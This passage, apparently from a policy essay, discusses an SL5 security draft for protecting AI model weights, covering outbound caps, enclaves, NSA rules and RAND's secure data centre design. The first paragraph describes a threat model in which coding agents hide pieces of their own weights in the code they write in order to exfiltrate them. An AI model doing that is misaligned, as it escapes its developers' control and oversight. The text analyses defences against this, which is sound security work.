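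The SL5 draft was written for automated research, and a company that relies on such research could adopt most of the draft. The models are part of the threat, because ten thousand agents that write code all day could hide pieces of their own weights in it, and a reviewer would struggle to see them. The cap limits how much can be sent out, whether the sender is a spy, a compromised server or the model. In the example above, the compressed file would take 29 days to leave the enclave, which is too short, so such a company should cut its outbound text until the figure is in years. Anything that leaves the enclave is still on a network with no outside connection, and somebody has to carry it out of the building.

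Timing is the difficulty for this company. The task force aims to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029, and the draft cites OpenAI's expectation that it will have automated researchers by 2028. Chip makers must design the required security features into an accelerator before they finalise it, and it is unclear whether suitable chips will exist in time. The company could install the cap, the enclaves and the shielding on today's hardware without waiting for the finished standard, then replace the accelerators later.

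For the company with classified customers, NSA's rules apply to the classified system whether or not they are a good benchmark. The customer may be able to supply Type 1 devices and a government accreditor, which would remove two of the draft's compromises. RAND's design for highly secure inference data centres also suits this work. RAND proposes strict separation between the parts of the system, data diodes (devices that let information flow in one direction only) and mathematical proofs for the most critical components. RAND believes companies could build such centres now with proven technology. The design's fixed software and limited connections rule out most commercial uses but are normal for a few thousand cleared users.

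But all this protects the weights only if the classified copy is the only one. If the company also sells the model to the public, the approved equipment on the classified side will mainly protect the government's questions, the model's answers, and any training on secret data. When the agency negotiates the contract, it could require the SL3 controls, an outbound cap and a yearly attack test on every system that holds a copy of the weights, including those the company runs for itself.
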